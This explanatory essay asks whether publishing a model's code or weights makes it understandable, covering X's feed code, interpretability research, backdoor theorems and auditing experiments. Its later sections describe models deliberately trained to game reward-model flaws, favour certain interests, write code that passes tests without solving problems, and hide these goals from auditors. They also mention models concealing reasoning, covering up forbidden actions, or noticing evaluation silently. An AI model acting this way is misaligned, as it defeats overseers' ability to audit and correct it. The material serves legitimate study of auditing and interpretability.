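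In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a broader criticism, listing ten limits of transparency as an ideal. One is that it favours seeing over understanding. Disclosure may also do little when the public has no power to act on it, and an organisation can release so much material that the important parts get lost. They argue that people should hold the whole system of staff, institutions and machines to account instead of examining one component. This is fair, but it can understate the value of partial disclosure. Readers of incomplete code may still disprove a rumour or learn what to ask for next, and both happened when Twitter published its code.

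### What readers learned from X's code

Twitter (now X) published much of the code behind its "For You" feed on 31 March 2023. Elon Musk, its owner, promised that outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

The feed combines written rules with learned predictions. A program collects candidate posts, and a model predicts how likely the user is to like each one, reply to it, report it and so on. The program then works out a score for each post:

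score = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₙpₙ

Each p is a predicted probability, which depends on the model's learned weights. Each c is a coefficient that engineers choose, such as 0.5 for a like. (X also calls these coefficients "weights".) Further rules then raise or lower some scores and remove certain posts.

Readers of Twitter's code learned most about its written rules. Solomon Messing, in an analysis for CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, used the code to refute reports that Twitter was demoting tweets about Ukraine. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found that the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. He warned that doubling a score need not double a tweet's audience, which also depends on how users react. Many people focused on a label in the code called "author_is_republican",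 but Fortune (2023) reported that observers could not tell from the code how the company used it.

Twitter withheld the trained models and the data, which it could not have released without violating users' privacy. Readers therefore could not work out why a given user saw a given tweet. The code also lacked the coefficients, which Twitter had to publish separately because engineers adjust them often and store them elsewhere. Narayanan considers data much more important than code here. Two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm.

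*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) is the most thorough examination. It covers the same repository after X updated it in September 2025, by which time it had grown to about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code until they reached either an answer or something X had not published. They count 13 such gaps, including the ranking model, the labels that X's Grok language model attaches to posts, and the coefficients, all 30 of which were set to zero in the published files. Some rules were fully readable, including one that drops every post more than 48 hours old.

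The history of X's paid blue checkmark shows how readers can lose the ability to answer a question from the code. In 2023, anyone could find the line that multiplied a subscriber's score. By 2025, X had removed that rule or left it in code that no longer ran, and the program instead passed the author's checkmark to the ranking model as an input. The checkmark might raise the score, lower it or have no effect. A reader can see that the model receives this information, but would need the learned weights, or at least a way to run the model with and without the checkmark, to find out what difference it makes.

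Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to settings that no longer existed, all in old code that the current feed never used. A careless reader could easily have reported those settings as live features. Bekavac and Mayer still think the release was useful, because it lets researchers ask for specific missing items under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to large platforms' data.

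In January 2026, ten days after Musk promised to open "all code" that determines recommendations (PPC Land, 2026), X published a rewritten system in a new repository. X said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and now relied mainly on a model based on Grok, a statement it repeated in its notes of 15 May (X, 2026). X also withheld the coefficients this time, citing security. "We have the code to run the algorithm, but we don't have the model," Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz complained in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

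Gregor Wiedemann, a media researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, thinks X no longer needs to program a political slant into the feed, because a model that learns what attracts reactions will learn to favour anger. This is plausible, but nobody could confirm it by reading the published code. Observing what ranking systems do provides better evidence. Bekavac and Mayer cite a randomised experiment on the platform which found that ranking by engagement amplified emotional posts hostile to other groups.

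X has since filled several of these gaps. In May 2026 it added a small trained model that anyone can run. X's technical notes, *Phoenix*, describe it as a frozen copy of a miniature version of the production model, trained on the same kind of live data. On 13 August X published the coefficients and the code that trains and runs the production model, but not that model's trained weights.

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the coefficients as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for a report. People quickly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and the next day X's engineers added a note to correct them. The coefficients multiply the model's predictions, not the number of likes and reports a post has received, and the predicted chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like.

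In an invented example, the model gives a user a 2 per cent chance of liking a post, which adds 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 to the score, and a 0.002 per cent chance of reporting it, which subtracts 234 × 0.00002, or about 0.005. The coefficient for reports is 468 times as large as the one for likes, but the predicted report changes the score only about half as much as the predicted like. A reader who has every coefficient still needs the model's predictions to know which posts will rank highly.

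*X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X said it wanted people to be able to find out whether the platform limits their reach, whether the system is fair and why they see particular posts. The August release helps most with the first aim. Readers can see which safety labels keep a post from strangers, and X is testing a tool that shows users the labels on their own accounts. Whether the system is fair and which posts people see depend much more on the learned model.

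All of this assumes that X runs the code it publishes. Outsiders cannot confirm this by reading the code, as Kroll and co-authors warned. Musk said in July 2026 that X would invite outside reviewers to compare the published code with the code it runs, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

### Amodei's "red herring"

In July 2025, a podcast interviewer asked Dario Amodei whether customers might replace Anthropic's models with open ones. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, Amodei replied that open source does not work the same way in AI, because people can see the source code of ordinary open-source software, whereas "here we can't see inside the model". He said the usual benefit of many people adding to one another's work doesn't quite carry over either. He called open source "a red herring" and said that what matters about a rival's model is whether it is good.

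Amodei's "we" includes Anthropic, which has the weights of its own Claude models and cannot simply read those either. His point is therefore a good reason to doubt that publishing weights explains a model, but it gives no reason to think that closed models are better understood. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* presents it as also a point about business, part of Amodei's view that vocabulary from earlier technologies, such as "commoditization", does not fit AI.

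Open-source projects improve through "pull requests", in which an outsider proposes a change and the maintainers review it before merging it. Nobel and colleagues argue that nobody can confidently propose an improvement to a model without being able to predict what the change will do. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said that the company's engineers would consider pull requests from the public. The engineers could read a proposed change to the ranking code, but they would have to test new model weights to see what the weights do.

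The usual reply to Amodei is that people don't need to see inside a model to benefit from having it. They can adapt it to a specialised task, test it without the developer's permission and build products on it. Nobel and colleagues note that companies including Goldman Sachs and AT&T used Meta's Llama models for work such as customer service and document review.

Amodei partly anticipated this reply. Large models have to run on expensive servers whether or not their weights are public, and cloud companies increasingly let customers fine-tune closed models. Anthropic was also looking at ways to let customers examine activations. These services could give a business much of what it wants from open weights, but the developer decides which services to offer and to whom. OpenAI, for example, restricts the data customers may use for fine-tuning and requires them to upload it to its servers. Such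 limits probably matter more to an independent researcher than to a company choosing the best model for the money, which was Amodei's subject.

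## Why can't the computation be read off the weights?

Anyone with a model's weights and inference code can calculate its exact output for any input. For a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next token, and the user can set the program to choose among tokens the same way each time. Different chips may round the last digits differently, but the user can record and check every step.

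Users of a closed model have nothing like this. Still, it falls short of understanding the model, because it gives only one answer at a time. A person can find out how a medical chatbot will answer a certain question by asking it, but to find out whether it will ever recommend a lethal dose, they would have to ask everything a patient might type. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. Making a claim about all of them requires a general account of what the weights compute. Training doesn't produce one, so people have to work it out.

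### A network that adds

Researchers have read the computation off the weights of a few very small networks. The best-known case is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add whole numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, except that the count returns to 0 at 113, so 60 + 70 makes 130 − 113 = 17. A programmer would write (a + b) % 113, and anyone who knows what the percent sign does could predict every answer.

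The network's inference code contains no such line. The code shows that the network turns each input into a list of 128 numbers, passes the lists through one layer of attention and then through 512 neurons (units that each output a single number), and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The answer with the highest score is the output. With other weights, the same code would give different answers.

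Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add pairs of numbers, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, because it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, with no change to the code, it began to add correctly, even for pairs it had never seen.

The weights look no more helpful. A person could look at each of the about 227,000 weights for one second and finish in under three days. The table that represents the inputs has 128 rows and 113 columns, one column for each number from 0 to 112, and its entries are unlabelled positive and negative decimals. There are only 12,769 possible sums, so anyone can run the network on all of them. This would show that the network adds, but not how, since a network that had memorised every sum would give the same results.

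Nanda and colleagues found the method by applying a Fourier transform to the table of inputs. The transform is a standard mathematical way to break a sequence of numbers into waves of different frequencies. A table of random numbers would contain some of every frequency, but this one contained significant amounts of only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of those six.

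The waves suggested that the network places numbers around a circle. For a wave of frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of the point reached by turning through the angle wa. It does the same for b. To add the numbers it has to add the angles, and it does this with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

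The attention layer and the neurons carry out these multiplications, and a similar identity gives the sine. The final weights then compare the total with each possible answer c. Leaving out a coefficient for each wave, the result is

score(c) = the sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over the frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

If c is the right answer, a+b−c is either 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1, its maximum. For a wrong answer, the waves are out of step and partly cancel. The table below shows this for 60 + 70, with values rounded to two decimal places.

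| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, which tie. The answer 25 shows why the network needs several waves. On the first wave alone, 25 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, but the second wave greatly lowers its total.

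A pattern in the weights might be a by-product that the network never uses, so Nanda and colleagues tested theirs by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing everything except those five cut its measured error by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple wave formulas without changing the network's accuracy.

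This is a full understanding of the network, because anyone with the formula can predict its answers without running it. But the files don't indicate that a Fourier transform would help, and the analysis took what the researchers call "significant amounts of manual effort" for a network that performs only one task. Kimi K3 has about 12 million times as many weights as this network.

### The same task, a different method

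An explanation of one network may not carry over to others that do the same job. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Others, including a version with simplified attention, used a method nobody had described before, the Pizza.

Both kinds of network place numbers around a circle. A Clock network adds the two numbers' angles, while a Pizza network finds their midpoint and works out which slice of the circle it falls in. On a clock face, 2 + 4, 1 + 5 and 8 + 10 all make 6, and the midpoints of these pairs all lie on the line from 3 to 9. The Pizza method fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 12 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, where all the slices meet.

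With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. When Zhong and colleagues cut one Pizza network down to a single circle, it got 33 per cent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91 per cent.

The researchers also used this weakness to tell the methods apart. In a Pizza network, each wave's contribution to the score is also multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which shrinks when a and b are nearly opposite. For each circle they isolated, the formula with this factor accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

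Both networks learn to add, and both have circles in their input tables, so an auditor who knew only the earlier research could easily have assumed that both used the Clock. Zhong and colleagues could switch networks from one method to the other by changing their width or how much they relied on attention. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas side by side, and others used more complicated methods that didn't involve circles.

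Readers can also make the opposite mistake and see disorder where there is none. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number seemed harder to interpret than those trained to add, because a Fourier transform found every frequency in them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of transform. Ordinary logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and discrete logarithms do the same in modular arithmetic. A transform suited to multiplication finds only a few frequencies and shows that the network multiplies by adding discrete logarithms.

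This is encouraging because other weights that look like noise may be orderly too. But these researchers knew the network was multiplying, so they knew what kind of mathematics to try. Nobody has such a compact description of what a language model does.

### What makes a language model harder

A language model uses the same weights for many different tasks. Researchers first hoped to explain neural networks one neuron at a time, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A single concept could also be spread over many neurons.

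The leading explanation has been *superposition*, the idea that a network fits in more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. Two neurons, for example, can represent three concepts:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the first neuron's value is −0.5, the concept could be B or C, and a reader has to look at the second neuron to tell which. To detect A, the next layer multiplies the two neurons' values by A's pattern and adds the results. This gives 1 if A is present and −0.5 if B or C is, and the network can then set negative values to zero. The scheme works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together, because if A and B are both present, the result for each is only 0.5.

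In a network like this, looking at neurons one at a time would mislead a reader, who would first have to find the patterns. A real model might have millions of patterns, and its files do not list them.

The effect of a weight also depends on the input. If a neuron outputs zero, the weights leading out of it have no effect for that input. Researchers call the part of a network that carries out a particular task a *circuit*. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute something different to each.

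Circuits are hard to identify conclusively. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites research in which a leading method for finding them gives markedly different results when researchers only paraphrase the prompts that define the task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that even in tiny networks trained to compute simple logical functions, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The number of possible interpretations grows exponentially with the size of the circuit.

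In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field believes. Cammarata's October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped to find the original example, in which an image network seemed to store the concept of a car among neurons for dogs. On a second look, nothing later in the network used that combination. Cammarata estimates from preliminary checks that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main job, counting strong positive and strong negative activations separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

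*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tested this more formally on a different Qwen model. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, a second AI model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations, the Qwen model's error rose by only 2.9 per cent.

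If these results hold up, much of the difficulty that people blamed on superposition came from poor tools. That would be an advance, but it would not make weights readable like source code, because the agents learned what the neurons do by running the model and experimenting on it. Their descriptions work best for strong activations, and Cammarata calls the broader argument a working hypothesis. Someone would still have to work out what all the neurons do together.

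In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers wanted to reverse-engineer language models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had tried. Descriptions that people have checked against ordinary text may not be reliable in those situations.

### A chip that engineers already understood

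In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether common methods of neuroscience could explain a system or would just find patterns in it. They applied the methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip, because engineers know exactly how it works. The chip was used in the Apple I and, in a slightly different version, in Atari's early game consoles.

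Jonas and Kording simulated all of the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors as it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every signal and repeat any experiment exactly, much as people can with a model whose weights they have.

They then disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling some stopped one game but not the other two. No transistor in the 6502 is specific to Donkey Kong or any other game. The transistors make up general-purpose parts, such as the circuits that add numbers, and a game can fail because it happens to rely on one of these parts at the wrong moment. A neuroscientist who saw the same result in a brain might wrongly conclude that the disabled part was responsible for the lost behaviour. Other methods picked up real features of the chip, including the clock signal that keeps it in step, but none revealed how it processes information.

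Jonas and Kording aimed their chip study at neuroscience, and it doesn't show that the methods used on AI models must fail. Nanda and colleagues also switched off parts of a network, but they had a formula that predicted what would happen. Checking that prediction is a much stricter test than seeing what breaks. In one way, though, the chip was the easier case, because people had designed it and there was a tidy explanation to find.

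### Limits in principle

Faster computers and better software will help, but computer scientists have proved that some of the difficulty will remain. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied how much computation it takes to find circuits in a basic type of neural network in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024). A researcher might want to find the smallest circuit that can produce a given behaviour on its own. Trying every combination of neurons is hopeless, since even the 512 neurons in the addition network can form about 10¹⁵⁴ combinations.

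Adolfi and colleagues proved that many requests of this kind are intractable. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, any method guaranteed to work on every network would need time that grows explosively with the network's size. For many requests, accepting an approximate answer does not help. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had reached a similar conclusion about understanding circuits in general, and argued that the problem would remain hard even if researchers overcame many other obstacles.

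These proofs cover the worst case. A particular trained network may be much easier to analyse, as the addition network was, and Adolfi and colleagues also identify less demanding questions that a computer can answer efficiently. But nobody can promise an efficient procedure that will find the smallest circuit behind a behaviour in any set of published weights.

Someone may also deliberately plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden flaw that lets anyone who knows a secret change the model's answers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that for certain simple kinds of model, a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor that no efficient test would detect, even if the tester had all the weights and the training data.

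Like modern encryption, the theorem relies on assumptions that certain mathematical problems can't be solved efficiently. For one kind of model, these problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For shallow neural networks, the problem is finding a faint pattern in random data. Nobody has proved either assumption, but many experts think both are true. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a result for testers who have only black-box access. It covers any kind of model and assumes only that secure digital signatures are possible.

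Goldwasser and her colleagues did not prove that a backdoor can be undetectable in a large language model when the tester has the weights. Their theorem also does not apply to bad tendencies that a model picks up by accident, which nobody has tried to hide. In 2024, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that people can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one.

Still, the theorem limits the claim that open weights make a model auditable, because advocates of open weights cannot guarantee that enough scrutiny will expose every backdoor. How often auditors find hidden goals in practice is a separate question, which researchers have tested by experiment.

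### Making weights easier to read

Since the original weights are so hard to read, some researchers try to split them into parts that make more sense. A table of weights W can be written as a sum of simpler tables:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one pattern in the incoming activations (v) and produces one pattern in the outgoing ones (u). There are endless ways to split a table like this, and most would be no easier to understand than the original. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore train the parts to meet four conditions:

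- Added together, the parts equal the original weights.
- As few of them as possible matter for any one input.
- Removing any combination of the others leaves the output almost unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

For the third condition, they look for the removals most likely to spoil the output, because random removals alone might let a poor way of splitting the weights pass by luck.

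In June 2025 Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey demonstrated an earlier version of the method on toy models, whose mechanisms they already knew (*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*). By April 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues had applied the new version to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They found, for example, two parts that work together to detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". They also edited the model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions, and the edit had the effect they intended. Editing weights this way is closer to repairing a line of code than further training is, because the researchers knew what they were changing and why.

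The approach is promising, but Kimi K3 has about 42,000 times as many weights as this model. Researchers also disagree about whether they need to split the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that neurons do not always correspond to individual, interpretable computations. Seven months later, Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, argued that neurons are good units to study as they are.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models that would be easier to read. They forced most of the weights to be exactly zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They trained these models on Python code and looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally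 well.

In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has just nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value if the mark is double and a negative value if it is single. An attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel) uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

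Another circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average, and predicted that the model would then leave out the second bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation had led them to a mistake that nobody had noticed, which is the kind of discovery advocates hope people will make with open weights.

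Interpreting each circuit by hand took about a day's work, and the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to build the most advanced models this way, or to use the method to explain existing ones completely. They have had some early success in linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that changing a concept in the first produces the matching change in the second. But they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

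*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* applies the idea to single weights. In sparse models, the researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually. The same was not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model used for comparison, even though it is fully open. The sparse models' weights were more readable because of how those models were trained.

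### Two laboratories change course

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced this first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith, Nanda and colleagues, describes the team's shift over the previous year from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical safety problems and measuring the results.

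A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote that the team had long aimed mainly to understand fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account has proved difficult.

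The team also had urgent reasons to change its priorities, and might have done so even if the older work had been going well. People who monitor AI models rely heavily on the reasoning that the models write out, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

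The decision therefore doesn't prove that a complete explanation is impossible, and Goodfire's researchers have become more hopeful about finding one. But it is strong evidence that publishing a model isn't enough to explain it. Anthropic's researchers have spent years on the problem with access to everything that went into Claude, which is more than outsiders have when they download an open model.

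The team's new work still depends on access to the inside of a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a tool trained to translate activations into ordinary sentences. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers learned this without being able to explain most of what the model's weights do.

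## Do auditors who have the weights find a model's hidden goals?

Since 2025, researchers have planted goals and habits in models and asked others to find them, to test whether people can audit a model that nobody can fully explain. The auditors have had some striking successes, but most of these came from using training data or inventive prompting, and the auditors have also missed a lot.

### Why no file states a goal

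No file in a release lists the model's goals. In a fully open release, the closest thing is the training code that defines the reward, a score that training pushes the model to increase. The model's goal can differ from that reward, because a model can learn to pursue something else that happened to earn the same score.

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. In training, they always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Anyone who had read the reward function or watched the agent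 play the training levels would probably have said its goal was the coin.

The goals "reach the coin" and "go right" both fit everything the agent did in training. So does "go to the tall wall at the end", and Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments to tell whether the agent was heading for the wall or just going right. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the "training-compatible goal set" as all the goals that would account for what the trained agent does in the situations it met during training. To narrow the set, an auditor has to test the agent in new situations or find evidence inside the model.

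It can be hard to guess which new situations will matter. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in the reward indicated that the agent would follow colour rather than shape.

A language model's beliefs are harder to infer than a dog's. People can often work out what a dog believes from what it does, because they know roughly what dogs want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that they are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer might not know the right one, might be flattering a user who holds the wrong view, or might be failing a test on purpose.

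Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, say there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. They had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move across a grid to a target square, and used its activations to reconstruct a rough map of where the model represented itself and the target. Its moves were broadly consistent with that map. In some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards the key. An observer could call this either a weak goal of collecting keys or a distraction.

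Arghal and colleagues conclude that auditors need to look inside a model as well as at its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that even this probably wouldn't settle the matter, because a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal description fits a system and so can't be objective. That may be true, but an auditor only needs a description of the model's goal that predicts what the model will do when it matters, even if it isn't the one correct description.

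### Anthropic's auditing game

To score auditors, researchers need a model whose goal they already know. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how the company made one in 2025 from its Claude 3.5 Haiku model. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI model that imitates human judgement to score answers. Anthropic invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It used made-up documents to teach Claude about all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

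The resulting model also exploited flaws that its training documents described but that it had not been trained to exploit. The only thing the 52 behaviours had in common was that, according to the documents, reward models scored them highly. Anthropic therefore concluded that the model had a general goal of doing whatever reward models score highly. Anthropic also trained the model never to reveal this goal.

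Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing any of this. They had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and one team had no access to the data. After the teams had investigated freely for a while, Anthropic told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain it and list any others with the same cause.

Three teams found the model's hidden goal. Auditors noticed odd habits in conversation, such as adding chocolate to a sushi recipe. They asked the model to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also started its reply with words written as private notes about what to leave out, and the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

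The breakthrough, though, was finding the small set of training documents about reward models' flaws. A team that had those documents could read the list of flaws or ask the model for all the information it could give about them. Only the team without the training data failed.

In the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into parts that people can label. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at the parts that became active and the training texts that activated each part most. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data, using the same sentence, found the documents just as well. The team's success is therefore not clear evidence that a sparse autoencoder can extract a secret from a model.

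The autoencoder proved more useful for explaining a particular answer. Searching the data for text like a chocolate omelette recipe returns only more recipes, which can't show why the model added the chocolate. The autoencoder showed that parts related to reward models' flaws were active while the model wrote the recipe. Anthropic switched those parts on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

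Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of four teams, and one failure does prove little. It also warns that a real model's faults may not trace back to a few documents that explain them. Both cautions make the game's results less encouraging for people who want to audit open-weight models. Open-weight releases normally leave out the training data, which helped the successful teams most, so outside auditors start without it.

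Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to get a model to state its own hidden goal, using an open copy of Anthropic's experiment built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of other versions of Llama, then trained a small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes each version describe its own behaviour. With the adapter attached, the copy described 16 of the 52 behaviours in reply to 100 general questions, compared with two without it, but it never mentioned the goal behind them.

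### AuditBench

A single model and four teams are too few to show which auditing methods work. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B (*AuditBench*, 2026). Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another withholds information from users who might harm animals, and another writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

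Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models to have each behaviour. Two learned it from 3,000 sample conversations containing examples of it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional AI with that behaviour, which the models then had to play. The team also trained every model not to admit its behaviour, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest. Before this step, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 51 per cent of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9 per cent. The team reports that the stronger method cut these rates to about 2 and 1 per cent.

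The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It worked in 13 set-ups, one with ordinary chat alone and 12 that each added a different tool. It investigated each model 16 times in each set-up. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

Three kinds of tool exploit the way a chatbot reads text. With text completion, the auditor gives the model a bare passage to continue, with no sign that it is in a conversation. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool in both a plain and a "scaffolded" form, in which a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

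| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| nothing | 35.5% |
| scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| the plain form of any of these three | 34.5–35.0% |
| results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five of the tools read or change activations. On the easiest models to audit, which were trained on documents and had the weaker concealment training, these five raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained on conversations with the same concealment training, they made almost no difference. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

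Some results were better than the averages. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a user brings up specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts by chatting. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed activity related to AI governance, it succeeded in eight of 16, and with a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two scaffolded prompting tools.

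Another model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the tools that read activations helped expose this bias. User sampling, which has the model write the user's messages, did help. The users in those messages often claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies.

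Shenoy and colleagues' adapters, which require the weights, did better than the older tools for looking inside a model. The adapters scored 59 per cent on AuditBench, against 53 per cent for the next-best tool in that comparison. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for their best prompting tool, so the adapters' real lead may be very small.

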